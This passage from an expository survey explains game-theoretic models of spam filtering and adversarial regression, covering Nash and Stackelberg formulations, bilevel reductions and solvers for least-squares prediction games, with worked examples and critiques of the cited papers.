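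The case for the approximation therefore rests on experiments. Tong and colleagues simulated five learners on data about wine quality, Boston house prices and PDF malware, with an attacker who responded optimally to the learners' models. On the wine data, for example, the attacker played a seller who wanted every wine to get a higher score. When the learners knew the attacker's parameters, their equilibrium models made smaller errors under attack than ordinary least squares or its two standard regularised forms, lasso and ridge regression. Most of this advantage remained when the learners' estimates of those parameters were wrong, and overestimating the attacker did less harm than underestimating it. Without an attack, lasso did better on the PDF data. The three rival methods are not designed for attacks, so the comparison shows the value of preparing for one. Measuring what a learner gains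 by also considering the other learners would require a comparison with a model trained against the same attacker without considering them.

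## The Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits first

The results for the Nash game apply only if the data generator writes its mail without knowing the filter. Spammers can often learn how the filter behaves by testing it. A spammer can open an account with the provider, send it several versions of an advertisement, see which ones arrive, and mail the best version to everyone else. The filter stays fixed while the spammer does this, so the provider has in effect moved first. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer therefore made the learner the leader of a Stackelberg game.

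Commitment removes the coordination problem that made uniqueness important in the Nash game. In the newsletter game, again with ρ_L = ρ_G = 0.1, the sender doesn't have to guess w if the provider publishes it first. The sender has only one best ẋ for each w, so the provider can work out its own objective value for every w and pick a w that minimizes it. Two weights, 1.31 and −1.31, tie for the minimum, but the tie is harmless because the sender sees which one the provider picked. More generally, as Brückner notes, if a Stackelberg game has several equilibria, they all give the leader the same objective value.

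The learner still has to predict the response, so it must know the generator's cost function and rely on the generator to minimise it. The generator sees w before it acts, so it only has to solve an ordinary optimisation problem. This suits a spammer who works by trial and error, although such a spammer may find a good message and miss the best one. The learner carries most of the risk, because if it misjudges how much rewording a message adds to the spammer's cost function, it prepares for the wrong response.

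### A bilevel programme

Let R(w) be the set of changed samples Ẋ that minimise the generator's cost θ_G(w, Ẋ). The learner then solves

min over w of [ max over Ẋ in R(w) of θ_L(w, Ẋ) ].

This is a *bilevel programme*, an optimisation problem that has a second optimisation problem among its constraints. The learner chooses w at the upper level, and the generator chooses Ẋ at the lower level. The maximum matters only if several of the generator's best responses tie, in which case it selects the one that is worst for the learner (the *pessimistic assumption*). Minimax training has almost the same form, but its maximum is taken over every allowed change to the data.

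Brückner and Scheffer cite a 1985 result by Jeroslow that bilevel programmes are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. This means that no known algorithm solves all of them in time that grows polynomially with their size, and most researchers believe that none exists.

A small example shows the source of the difficulty. Suppose a sender chooses one number ẋ between 0 and 1 to make the score w·ẋ as low as possible. The best response is 1 for every negative w and 0 for every positive w. As w passes through zero, the response jumps between 0 and 1, and the learner's cost can jump with it. With many features there are many such switches, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations.

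Even when both cost functions are smooth, limits on the messages can leave the learner's cost without a gradient at some points. As w changes, the generator's response may change smoothly until it reaches a limit and then stop abruptly, which creates a kink in the learner's cost. General-purpose methods replace the lower problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy, then relax those conditions. According to Brückner and Scheffer, these methods do not always reach even a local optimum and can handle only small problems.

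### One equation per message

Brückner and Scheffer avoid the kinks by letting the generator move each message anywhere in the feature space. They penalize the squared distance of each move and assume that the generator's loss ℓ_G is convex and has a continuous derivative. The lower problem can then be simplified in five steps.

1. The generator's cost is a sum with one part for each message, so the generator can treat each message separately. For message i it minimises c_G,i·ℓ_G(w·ẋ_i, y_i) + (ρ_G/n)·½‖ẋ_i − x_i‖².
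2. The first term is convex and the second is strictly convex, so there is exactly one best ẋ_i. R(w) therefore has a single member, and the maximum in the learner's problem disappears.
3. At the best ẋ_i the gradient is zero, so c_G,i·ℓ′_G·w + (ρ_G/n)·(ẋ_i − x_i) = 0. It follows that ẋ_i = x_i + τ_i·w for some number τ_i. The sender moves the message only along w, because moving it at right angles to w would cost something and leave the score unchanged.
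4. The new score is w·ẋ_i = w·x_i + τ_i‖w‖². Putting this into the gradient condition gives an equation with τ_i as its only unknown:

   τ_i + (n·c_G,i/ρ_G)·ℓ′_G(w·x_i + τ_i‖w‖², y_i) = 0.
5. The learner minimises its own cost at the new scores,

   Σ_i c_L,i·ℓ_L(w·x_i + τ_i‖w‖², y_i) + ρ_L·½‖w‖²,

   over w and τ_1, …, τ_n, subject to the n equations from step 4.

For a given w, each equation has exactly one solution because its left side always rises with τ_i. The email provider's data has 541,713 terms, so the generator could change about 217 million entries in a sample of 400 messages. After the reduction, 400 numbers describe the generator's whole response.

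The same formula for ẋ_i holds at a Nash equilibrium, but there the learner adjusts w as if the messages were fixed. In the Stackelberg game, it accounts for how the shift τ_i‖w‖² depends on w. Larger weights give the sender a bigger drop in score for each unit of movement, so the learner has a reason to keep them small, in addition to the penalty on w.

The theorem also has much weaker assumptions than the uniqueness theorem for the Nash game. It does not require the two losses to have equal curvature, and it places no lower bound on ρ_L·ρ_G. The reduction therefore covers senders who cut a message's odds of being spam by far more than a factor of four, the limit in the Nash theorem.

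In exchange, the learner gives up a guarantee of finding the best filter, because the reduced problem is generally not convex in w and the τ_i together. Brückner and Scheffer solve it by sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. This works if the learner's loss is twice continuously differentiable and the generator's loss is three times continuously differentiable. The method finds a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but a better filter may exist.

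### Messages that nobody can write

The theorem requires the feature map, which turns each message into a vector, to be *surjective*, meaning that every vector in the feature space must come from at least one message. Several messages may share a vector, since both players' costs depend only on the vector.

Word features do not meet this requirement, because an email cannot contain 0.7 or −0.2 of a word. Brückner and Scheffer still used word features in their experiments, so the reduced game is an approximation there.

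The approximation changes how the sender behaves. Suppose the sender's loss is the score and the cost factors are equal for all messages. Deleting a word with weight w_j lowers the score by w_j but adds a penalty of ρ_G/2 in the same units, so a real spammer deletes the word only if w_j is above ρ_G/2. The modelled spammer instead reduces the value of every positively weighted word by w_j/ρ_G, however small the weight. It makes thousands of tiny changes where a real spammer would make a few whole ones or none. The squared distance also gives the same penalty for deleting the product's name as for deleting a filler word.

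In a zero-sum game, extra freedom for the generator could only increase the loss that the learner expects, so any error would make the filter too cautious. Here the filter can be too cautious or too confident. In the model, spammers can disguise their messages more finely than they can in reality, but honest senders also trim fractions of words to help their mail through, which makes the learner too confident about legitimate mail.

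### Three losses for the generator

The equation for τ_i depends on what the sender gains from a lower score, and Brückner and Scheffer work out three cases.

The simplest loss is the *linear loss* ℓ_G(z) = z, for a sender who always wants a lower score and values each further reduction equally. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so the equation gives τ_i = −n·c_G,i/ρ_G. With equal cost factors, every message's score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_G.

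Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1. The score will fall by κ after the filter is released, so old spam has to score at least 1 + κ to keep that margin. Old legitimate mail needs a margin of only 1 − κ, because the same fall increases its margin. For example, if ‖w‖² = 2 and ρ_G = 4, then κ is 0.5, so old spam has to score at least 1.5 and old legitimate mail at most −0.5.

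Li and Shawe-Taylor had described a support vector machine with uneven margins of this kind in 2003, for sorting Chinese documents. Brückner and Scheffer regard the two methods as differing only in notation, because suitable values of ρ_G and the cost factors reproduce any non-negative κ. The game does add an explanation of where the margins come from. As ρ_G grows, the sender moves less, κ shrinks to zero and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

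The two methods differ more while the learner is searching for w, because in the game κ changes with every trial filter. For legitimate mail, the term −κ also adds negative curvature to the loss, which can make the problem non-convex. The learner's objective is still convex if ρ_L·ρ_G is at least twice the total weight the learner puts on legitimate mail. If half the weight is on legitimate mail, the condition is ρ_L·ρ_G ≥ 1.

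Brückner and Scheffer justify the uneven margins by saying that spam varies greatly while legitimate mail stays almost unchanged. But with equal cost factors, the linear loss makes both kinds of mail move equally far. If κ exceeds 1, the required margin for legitimate mail becomes negative, so the learner accepts a filter that blocks a legitimate message as written, on the assumption that the sender will reword it, which most honest senders will not do. Giving legitimate messages a very small cost factor c_G,i restores their margin to nearly 1.

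The *logistic loss* ℓ_G(z) = log(1 + e^z) deals with most of this problem without special cost factors. Its slope is close to 0 for a message that the filter delivers easily, so a sender whose mail already gets through has little reason to change it. The equation for τ_i becomes

τ_i·(1 + e^(−w·x_i − τ_i‖w‖²)) + n·c_G,i/ρ_G = 0.

This has no simple closed-form solution, because τ_i appears both inside and outside the exponential. A numerical solver has to find the τ_i and w together. Brückner and Scheffer used Ipopt. The following table compares the two responses for equal cost factors and ‖w‖²/ρ_G = 2.

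| Original score | Score after response, linear loss | Score after response, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | −3.00 | −1.40 |
| −3 | −5.00 | −3.09 |

A message that starts at −3 hardly moves under the logistic loss, but moves as far as any other message under the linear loss. The logistic sender also stops short of the full possible reduction on spam, because each step towards delivery makes the next one less valuable.

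In the *worst-case loss*, ℓ_G = −ℓ_L, the generator gains whatever the learner loses. The reduction does not apply when ℓ_L is curved, because the generator's loss is then not convex. Brückner therefore returns to the bilevel programme and replaces the penalty on movement with a limit. The generator can move each message to any point within a ball around its original position, and it picks the most damaging one. The two levels then merge into a single minimax problem. If the learner uses the hinge loss, this is a variant of the support vector machine for invariances, which Teo, Globerson and colleagues published in 2007 to make a classifier withstand the worst of a given set of transformations.

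For any one filter w, some radius reproduces the effect of a given ρ_G, but that radius changes with w, so a game with a fixed radius matches the original only loosely. A fixed ball limits the sender to the same distance against every filter, whereas a sender penalized for movement moves further when the filter's weights are larger, because the same move then achieves more.

If the ball has radius r, the most damaging move shifts a score by r‖w‖ towards the wrong side of the boundary, so the required margin becomes 1 + r‖w‖ for both spam and legitimate mail. A zero-sum learner therefore treats newsletter writers as if they were trying to get themselves blocked. With the linear loss, the learner instead assumes that they want their mail delivered, and the margin for legitimate mail is 1 − κ.

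### The generator as leader

Brückner and Scheffer cite work by Liu and Chawla (2009) and by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011) that uses the opposite order, in which the data generator leads and the learner follows. The generator commits to a change in the data, knowing that the learner will see it and fit the best model to the changed data.

Brückner and Scheffer object that this makes the learner's task too easy. If a spammer disclosed how future mail would differ from past mail, the provider would have an ordinary training problem, but real spammers don't disclose this before the provider has to choose a filter.

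Brückner's thesis takes the objection further by considering what the learner could have seen. If the provider reacts to the new mail, for instance when messages arrive overnight and need sorting only in the morning, it does not need a game to predict that mail, and the remaining problem is covariate shift. If the provider has not seen the mail and the spammer has not seen the filter, neither player follows the other, and the Nash game is the right model.

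This argument is convincing as a guide to building a filter, but less so if the aim is to predict the spammer. A spammer who knows that the provider will soon retrain on the campaign has reason to choose a change that will still work after the retraining, and the generator-first game models that choice. Brückner accepts that such a model finds the best change for the generator, but he wants to find the best filter.

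### What commitment is worth

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) restates a known result for two-player games with continuous actions. If the follower has exactly one best response to every action of the leader, the leader's loss at a Stackelberg equilibrium is no higher than at any Nash equilibrium. Under this condition, a learner that commits first by revealing its filter to a spammer does at least as well as it would at a Nash equilibrium.

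Let (w*, Ẋ*) be the Nash equilibrium with the lowest cost for the learner. If the learner commits to w*, the generator will choose Ẋ*, because Ẋ* is a best response to w* by the definition of a Nash equilibrium and the best response is unique. This commitment gives the learner the same cost as the equilibrium, so its best commitment gives a cost that is no higher.

The follower has no such guarantee and may gain or lose from the order of play. In the newsletter game it loses:

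| Order of moves | Filter w | Newsletter ẋ | Provider's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (one of the two good equilibria) | 1.48 | −1.48 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Provider first | 1.31 | −1.54 | 0.211 | 0.244 |
| Sender first | 1.54 | −1.31 | 0.244 | 0.211 |

A provider that moves first chooses a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty on w. Because the filter is weaker, the sender has to write more plainly to get the newsletter delivered, which raises its movement cost. Each player would rather lead than follow, a case that Fiez and colleagues call non-concurrent. In other games, both players do better when one particular player leads.

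Fiez and colleagues note that the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide in zero-sum games whose cost function is convex in the leader's action and concave in the follower's, so the leader gains nothing by committing. In the newsletter game, the provider gains because it can shift part of the work onto the sender, but the gain is only about 2% of the provider's cost. Commitment helps more by ruling out the mismatch between equilibria, which costs each player 2.41.

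The guarantee can fail when the follower has several best responses. Suppose filter A leaves a spammer indifferent between two templates, one giving the provider a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 10, while filter B gives a loss of 5 whatever the spammer sends. Filter A and the harmless template form a Nash equilibrium in which the provider's loss is 0. A provider that commits first and makes the pessimistic assumption expects a loss of 10 with filter A, so it chooses B and has a loss of 5. Such ties cannot arise in Brückner and Scheffer's reduction, because the squared movement cost always gives the generator a single best response. They can arise with real spammers, who must keep or delete whole words, and handling them requires other methods.

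Even with a unique response, the guarantee applies only to the best possible commitment, and the solver may stop at a local optimum that is worse than the Nash filter. A learner that can compute a Nash equilibrium can guard against this by starting the solver from the Nash filter and keeping the new filter only if its cost is lower. The comparison also relies on the learner's estimate of the generator's costs. If that estimate is wrong, the generator may respond differently than predicted, and the guarantee no longer holds.

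Commitment must also be binding. Once the newsletter's sender has settled on −1.54, the provider could lower its cost slightly, from 0.211 to 0.207, by changing its weight from 1.31 to 1.46. If the sender expects this, −1.54 is no longer its best choice, and as the players adjust to each other they move back towards the Nash equilibrium. A provider that retrains as soon as new mail arrives therefore cannot count on the leader's advantage, and which player leads depends partly on how fast each can change its action.

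Fiez and colleagues also study the case where both players learn by taking gradient steps. The leader's gradient combines the direct effect of its action on its own cost with the indirect effect through the follower's response. The follower has to learn much faster than the leader, so that it is always close to its best response when the leader takes a step. In zero-sum games, any stable point that this process converges to is at least a local Stackelberg equilibrium. In non-zero-sum games, the process may instead converge to a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, or it may cycle. A learner that trains this way against a profit-seeking opponent therefore can't conclude from convergence alone that it has found its best commitment.

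## Harder Stackelberg games: several best responses, realistic limits and global solutions

### Ties between best responses

A learner that commits first must predict how the generator will respond, which is harder when several responses are equally good for the generator. Suppose an advertisement contains the word "free", and a provider's spam filter gives that word a weight w between 0 and 2. The spammer loses w if it keeps the word, because the word raises the message's spam score, and 1 if it deletes the word, because the advertisement then sells less. The provider's loss is 2 − w if the word stays, because a larger weight catches more spam, and 2 if the word is deleted.

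| Filter weight w | Spammer's best response | Provider's loss, optimistic | Provider's loss, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | keep | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | keep or delete | 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | delete | 2 | 2 |

Under the optimistic assumption, the spammer breaks the tie in the provider's favour, so the provider chooses w = 1 and expects a loss of 1. Under the pessimistic assumption, the provider should choose a weight just below 1. A weight of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.01 and a weight of 0.999 gives 1.001, so moving closer to 1 always helps slightly and no weight is best. Staying just below 1 adds very little to the provider's loss, while choosing w = 1 risks a loss of 2 if the spammer breaks the tie the other way.

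In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) defend the pessimistic assumption by arguing that an attacker who evades filters will probably choose the most harmful of its best responses. They find the optimistic assumption more reasonable when an attacker tampers with the training data first and the learner follows, since the learner has no hostile intent. A spammer who only wants profit also has no reason to prefer the most harmful response, so in a non-zero-sum game the pessimistic assumption is easier to defend as a precaution than as a prediction of the attacker's choice.

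The squared movement cost in Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model rules out such ties. In the example, this means the spammer can delete any fraction d of the word at a cost of d². The spammer then minimises w·(1 − d) + d², and the only solution is d = w/2. The provider's loss becomes 2 − w + ½w², which has no jump, but the tie disappears only because the model allows part of a word to be deleted.

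### An attacker that chooses a distribution

Benfield and colleagues wanted to keep whole words without giving up continuous optimisation. Their attacker does not edit old messages. It chooses how often each word should appear and then draws new messages at random. For each word j it controls two numbers, β_j, which is the share of messages without the word, and α_j, which sets how sharply the formula separates "absent" from "present". Before training, the method draws a fixed random number v between 0 and 1 for every word in every message. The feature value is then

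½·(tanh(α_j·(v − β_j)) + 1).

When α_j is large, the formula gives almost 0 if v is below β_j and almost 1 if v is above it. For example, with α_j = 100 and β_j = 0.7, the word is present if v is 0.8 and absent if v is 0.6. The formula gives a fraction of a word only when v is very close to 0.7.

Let p denote all the attacker's parameters. The learner minimises its logistic loss on the old messages plus its loss on the generated ones. The attacker minimises a logistic loss that reverses the labels of its own messages and has no movement penalty.

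The attacker's problem is not convex. Changing α_j to −α_j and β_j to 2v − β_j produces the same message, so an attacker writing a single message has at least two equally good settings. Halfway between them, α_j is zero and every word is half present, which can be worse for the attacker than either setting. This could not happen if the attacker's objective were convex. The tie does not harm the learner, because it classifies the same message either way.

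Without convexity, a zero gradient no longer identifies a best response. Benfield and colleagues therefore start from the lowest cost the attacker can reach against a given filter, V(w) = min over p of θ_G(w, p). The best responses are exactly the settings with θ_G(w, p) ≤ V(w), whatever the shape of θ_G. From this description they derive equations that a locally optimal filter should satisfy:

1. The gradient of θ_L with respect to w is zero.
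2. The gradient of θ_L with respect to p equals λ times the gradient of θ_G with respect to p, for some λ ≥ 0.
3. The gradient of θ_G with respect to p is zero. They add this equation because the first two do not guarantee that p is a good response for the attacker.

For 1,000 words there are 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns, so an exact solution may not exist. The Levenberg–Marquardt method searches for values that minimize the sum of squared errors in the equations. At each step it solves linear approximations of the equations, with a damping term that keeps the step well defined.

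The first of these equations holds the attacker's data fixed while the learner adjusts w, so it omits the filter's effect on the attacker's response, which is the reason for modelling commitment. Suppose the follower's cost is (p − w)² and the leader's cost is (w − 1)² + p². The follower's best response is p = w, so the leader's best commitment is w = ½. But the first equation requires w = 1, and the three equations together have no solution. The theorem of Benfield and colleagues excludes this game by assuming that the follower's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from its nearest best response. A smooth cost is level at an unconstrained minimum and at first rises only with the square of the distance, so the assumption can hold there only if all nearby responses are equally good.

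### Spam and fake reviews over time

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and on 3,185,845 genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each collection and tested on the later ones year by year. They represented each item by which of the 1,000 most common words it contained. The attacker could generate only spam or fake reviews, between 5% and 25% as many as the training data contained.

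They measured performance with the P₄ score,

P₄ = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)·(FP + FN)),

where TP is the number of spam messages blocked, TN the number of legitimate messages delivered, FP the number of legitimate messages blocked and FN the number of spam messages delivered. A filter that blocks everything has a P₄ of 0. On mail that is 80% spam, the same filter would get 0.89 on the more common F1 score.

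The baselines were ordinary logistic regression and the 2011 Stackelberg model. On email, the new method was generally worse than logistic regression up to 2001. From 2003 on, at least one of its settings beat the 2011 model every year. On reviews, the 2011 model beat every setting of the new method from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 on, at least one setting matched or beat the 2011 model each year, and all of them beat it from 2012 to 2014. Benfield and colleagues show the scores only in graphs, so the size of the gains is hard to state exactly.

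Small amounts of generated data, usually 5% or 7.5%, worked best, while 25% gave the worst email results in every year except 2003. This variation affects the comparison because "at least one setting" means the best of seven, picked after the test results are known, whereas a provider has to choose a setting before the future mail arrives.

Results also depended heavily on where the search started, especially on the initial β. Starting from the word frequencies of a random sample of real messages was the most reliable. (The printed formula sets β_j to the share of messages that contain the word, although β_j stands for the share without it.) The initial α_j was 1,000, and at that sharpness a small change in β_j leaves nearly all generated messages unchanged. The attacker's gradient is then close to zero for most words at almost any starting point, so the equations can hold even if the attacker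 hasn't found a good response. This would explain the sensitivity to the starting point. It also suggests that some of the benefit came from adding resampled spam to the training data, which would not require the learner to anticipate anything.

### Keeping the message meaningful

The 2024 attacker can write anything. Its ideal spam contains every word the filter counts as innocent and none it counts as suspicious, even if the message no longer advertises anything. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, argue that training against such messages makes a classifier too pessimistic and reduces its accuracy on real mail. Their new attacker starts from real messages and must keep each altered version close to its original.

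They represent each message as a vector computed by BERT, a language model from Google, and measure closeness by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(ẋ_i, x_i) = ẋ_i·x_i / (‖ẋ_i‖·‖x_i‖) ≥ δ.

The threshold δ limits how far the attacker can change a message. A value of 0.9 allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees, and 0.999 allows about 2.6 degrees. Messages with similar meanings should point in similar directions, so an attacker can replace words with near-synonyms but not replace the message with gibberish.

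Benfield and colleagues illustrate this with a filter trained to separate an order confirmation from a warning that the reader's account "has been compromised". A spammer rewrites the warning to say that the account is in danger and that a click will fix it. This version has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and gives the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gives a lower loss, 0.443, but its similarity is 0.735. An unrestricted attacker would therefore send the random letters, but requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 would rule them out and still allow the rewording. Benfield and colleagues say that the reworded message evades the filter. But by their formula, a loss of 0.869 corresponds to a spam probability of about 58%, so a filter that blocks anything above 50% would still catch it.

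Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors. Making a vector ten times longer leaves its similarity to the original unchanged but multiplies its weighted sum w·ẋ_i by ten. If any allowed direction gives a negative sum, the attacker can lower the score without limit by lengthening the vector. If every allowed direction gives a positive sum, the attacker can always lower the score further by shrinking the vector towards zero. In both cases the attacker has no best response for the learner to anticipate, so the model would also need a limit on length.

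The solution method extends the one from 2024. The limits add conditions of the form "a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a·b = 0", since a limit affects the solution only when the attacker has reached it. The function √(a² + b²) − a − b is zero exactly when these conditions hold, so setting it to zero turns them into equations for the Levenberg–Marquardt method. The equation for w still treats the attacker's data as fixed.

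### What the limits achieved

The 2025 experiments used the same two collections, with 512 numbers per message and reviews only up to 2012. The attacker could alter 1, 2, 5 or 10 training messages, and δ was 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. The results use the best of these twelve settings for each test year, which again favours the new method. Both the restricted and the unrestricted method beat ordinary logistic regression in every year on both collections. The 2011 model did worse than both methods on email in every year except 2006, and it struggled to beat logistic regression on reviews. Benfield and colleagues suggest that its squared distance is poorly suited to these vectors.

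The comparison over 100 random starting points is more informative. With two altered messages and δ = 0.999, the restricted method gave much more consistent results than the unrestricted one, whose quality depended on a lucky starting point. Giving the attacker more freedom led to worse results, with the median filter for δ = 0.9 consistently the worst of the three.

This consistency may partly reflect how little the restricted attacker changes. Benfield and colleagues report the distance between the yearly P₄ scores of the median restricted filter and those of logistic regression. For δ = 0.999, it ranges from 0.0068 with one altered message to 0.0214 with ten. If these figures refer to the eight yearly email tests, as the years they discuss suggest, then even at the largest distance the scores typically differ by less than one percentage point in a given year. The strictest threshold would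 also forbid the rewording in their example, which has a similarity of 0.992. However, the example uses shorter vectors, so its similarities may not be directly comparable.

### How far reversed labels are from a zero-sum game

In both papers, the attacker's loss is the learner's logistic loss with the label reversed. For a spam message with score s, this is log(1 + e^s), the same as the generator's loss in Nash logistic regression. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's loss would be −log(1 + e^(−s)). Attackers with these two losses value a given drop in score differently, but both always prefer a lower score.

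The difference in value matters if the attacker has to weigh a lower score against a cost, as in the 2011 game. The 2025 attacker has a fixed limit for each message and no movement cost, so it would push every score as low as the limit allows, just as a zero-sum attacker would. If best responses exist, the two games therefore lead to the same filter, and the model is effectively minimax training. All tied responses also give each message the same score, so the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions lead to the same result.

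Reversing the label for legitimate mail would have the same drawback as a zero-sum loss, because both imply that honest senders want to be blocked.

### Why squared loss allows a global solution

None of these methods guarantees the best possible filter, because each can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal or merely stationary. The problem is much easier when the model predicts a number and both players have squared losses. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020) with the first method that solves this game globally.

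Let y_i be the true value for instance i and t_i the value that the generator would like the model to predict. A wine seller, for example, may want every wine to get a quality score of at least 8. The generator minimises

Σ_i (w·ẋ_i − t_i)² + ρ_G·Σ_i ‖ẋ_i − x_i‖²,

and the learner minimises Σ_i (w·ẋ_i − y_i)², with no penalty on w. The generator again moves each instance only along w, and with squared loss the result has a simple formula. If a = ‖w‖²/ρ_G, the prediction after the move is

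(w·x_i + a·t_i) / (1 + a).

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the generator's target. If a wine's original prediction is 5, the target is 8 and a is ½, the new prediction is 6. Larger weights give the target more influence.

The learner can now put this formula into its own cost, which removes the generator from the problem. The new cost is not convex in w, but it depends on w only through the predictions w·x_i and the length ‖w‖. To find out whether any model has a total loss below some number q, the learner can treat a as a separate variable and ask whether

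Σ_i (w·x_i + a·t_i − (1 + a)·y_i)² − q·(1 + a)²

is negative anywhere on the surface ‖w‖² = ρ_G·a. Both the expression and the surface are quadratic, and there is only one constraint. For this special case a theorem called the *S-lemma* gives an exact test. If the expression is never negative on the surface, then adding some multiple λ of the constraint makes it non-negative everywhere, and a computer can verify that by checking the eigenvalues of a matrix. Logistic loss gives neither an explicit response nor quadratic functions, so this argument does not apply to it.

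Like the 2011 model, the game assumes that the generator can move its data anywhere and that the learner knows the generator's cost function. Squared loss also penalizes predictions above the generator's target, so a wine seller with a target of 8 would alter the data to lower a prediction of 9.

### From thirty programmes to one

Bishop and colleagues found the lowest achievable loss by bisection. They started with an interval that contained it, tested the midpoint, kept the half that contained the answer and repeated the process. Each test required solving a *semidefinite programme*, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. If the interval is 1,000 wide and the required precision is one millionth, this takes about 30 tests, roughly the number Wang and colleagues needed in their experiments. The guarantee assumes that every programme is solved exactly,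 but real solvers return approximations, and the errors can accumulate.

Wang and colleagues proved that a single semidefinite programme is enough. They made the unknown loss q one of the variables and found the largest q such that no model has a loss below q. They then changed coordinates so that most of the matrix became diagonal. This splits the eigenvalue condition into n + 1 small conditions, where n is the number of features, and gives a *second-order cone programme*, which is much faster to solve. After one decomposition of a matrix with n + 1 rows, the work per solver step falls from order n³ to order n.

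On synthetic data with 1,000 instances and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite programme took 178 and the cone programme took 0.37. Wang and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 20,000 times over bisection, which excludes the 0.41 seconds for the matrix decomposition. Including it brings the speed-up to nearly 10,000 times. With 6,000 features, the cone programme took about 3 seconds and the decomposition about 11.

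They also compared accuracy on 1,599 red wines, with sellers who wanted every score to be at least 6 or at least 8. The three global methods had lower average errors than both ridge regression and a local solver for the 2011 formulation. On 52,397 blog posts, with a generator that wanted lower forecasts of the number of comments, the global methods again had the lowest errors, and the cone programme was about 1,000 times faster than bisection. The manipulation was simulated in both cases, so these results show that solving the assumed game well reduces error, but they don't show whether real sellers or bloggers would play it.

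### Least squares on a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found a change of variables that makes the problem simpler still. They replaced w and a with

u = 2w / (√ρ_G·(1 + a)) and b = (a − 1)/(a + 1).

The squared length of u plus b² is always 1, so every model corresponds to a point on the unit sphere. In the new variables, the manipulated prediction is (√ρ_G/2)·u·x_i + ½(1 + b)·t_i, which is linear in u and b. The game becomes a least-squares problem whose only constraint is that the solution must lie on the sphere. Standard iterative methods can solve it without a cone programme or a full matrix decomposition.

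One point on the sphere, b = 1, corresponds to no finite model, because a would have to be infinite. The equivalence theorem therefore assumes that a best model exists. This assumption can fail if the players agree, meaning that the generator also wants every prediction to be correct (t_i = y_i). The learner then gains by making its weights ever larger, because larger weights let the generator correct the predictions with smaller changes to the data. Unless some model already fits the data perfectly, no finite model is best.

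In April 2026, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, proposed a still simpler algorithm for the sphere problem. It keeps two copies of the unknown vector and repeats three steps:

1. Move the first copy to reduce the least-squares error while keeping it near the second.
2. Put the second copy on the sphere by rescaling a vector to length 1.
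3. Update a running total of the disagreement between the copies, which pulls them together in the next round.

The first step solves a linear system with the same matrix every time, so the algorithm can factorise that matrix once and reuse the result. Wei and colleagues compared this version with the 2021 cone programme and with LTRSR, the fastest earlier iterative solver for the sphere problem. The table gives some of the running times in seconds.

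| Features | Instances | Non-zero entries | Cone programme | LTRSR | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | all | 27.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | all | 31.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 100 | 516.4 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 342.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 489.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The new algorithm is always faster than the cone programme here, but it clearly beats LTRSR only on extremely sparse data with more features than instances. Most of the improvement at this scale comes from the sphere formulation, which both iterative methods use.

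Wei and colleagues also claim that their algorithm always reaches a global optimum. Their proof shows only that it converges to a stationary point. To conclude that this point is a global optimum, they rely on a theorem that the two-copy problem and its dual have the same optimal value. That theorem is false in general, because the dual gives the minimum over the whole ball, and this can be lower than the minimum on the sphere.

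A game with one feature and two instances shows the consequence. The feature values are 2 and 0, the true values are 0.2 and 3, the generator's targets are 0 and 6, and ρ_G = 1. The best weight is 1, with a loss of 0.64. A weight of −1 has a higher loss, 1.44, but every nearby weight is worse. If the algorithm starts at −1, with the running total at zero and a penalty of 10 on disagreement between the copies, it stays there.

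On the wine, building and insurance data that Wei and colleagues tested, the algorithm's loss differed from the cone programme's by less than 0.01%, so such failures may be rare in practice. A user can also check any particular answer, because a stationary point is globally optimal exactly when H + νI has no negative eigenvalue. Here H is the matrix of the least-squares problem, ν is the multiplier of the sphere constraint and I is the identity matrix. In the example, the weight of −1 fails this test and the weight of 1 passes it.

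## How the solutions differ from minimax training

Unlike a minimax learner, a Nash or Stackelberg learner needs an estimate of the data generator's costs. Brückner and Scheffer argue that using this estimate often leads to a better filter, because minimax training tends to rest on "overly pessimistic" assumptions about the generator. Games small enough to solve by hand show where this pessimism comes from. They also show that minimax training sometimes gives the same filter as the equilibrium, and that one version of minimax training is too optimistic.

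### Honest senders treated as hostile

Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores at or above a threshold t. Half the mail is legitimate and scores 1, and the other half is spam and scores 3. Senders can change a message's score, and they are willing to move it by at most 1.5 to get the message delivered.

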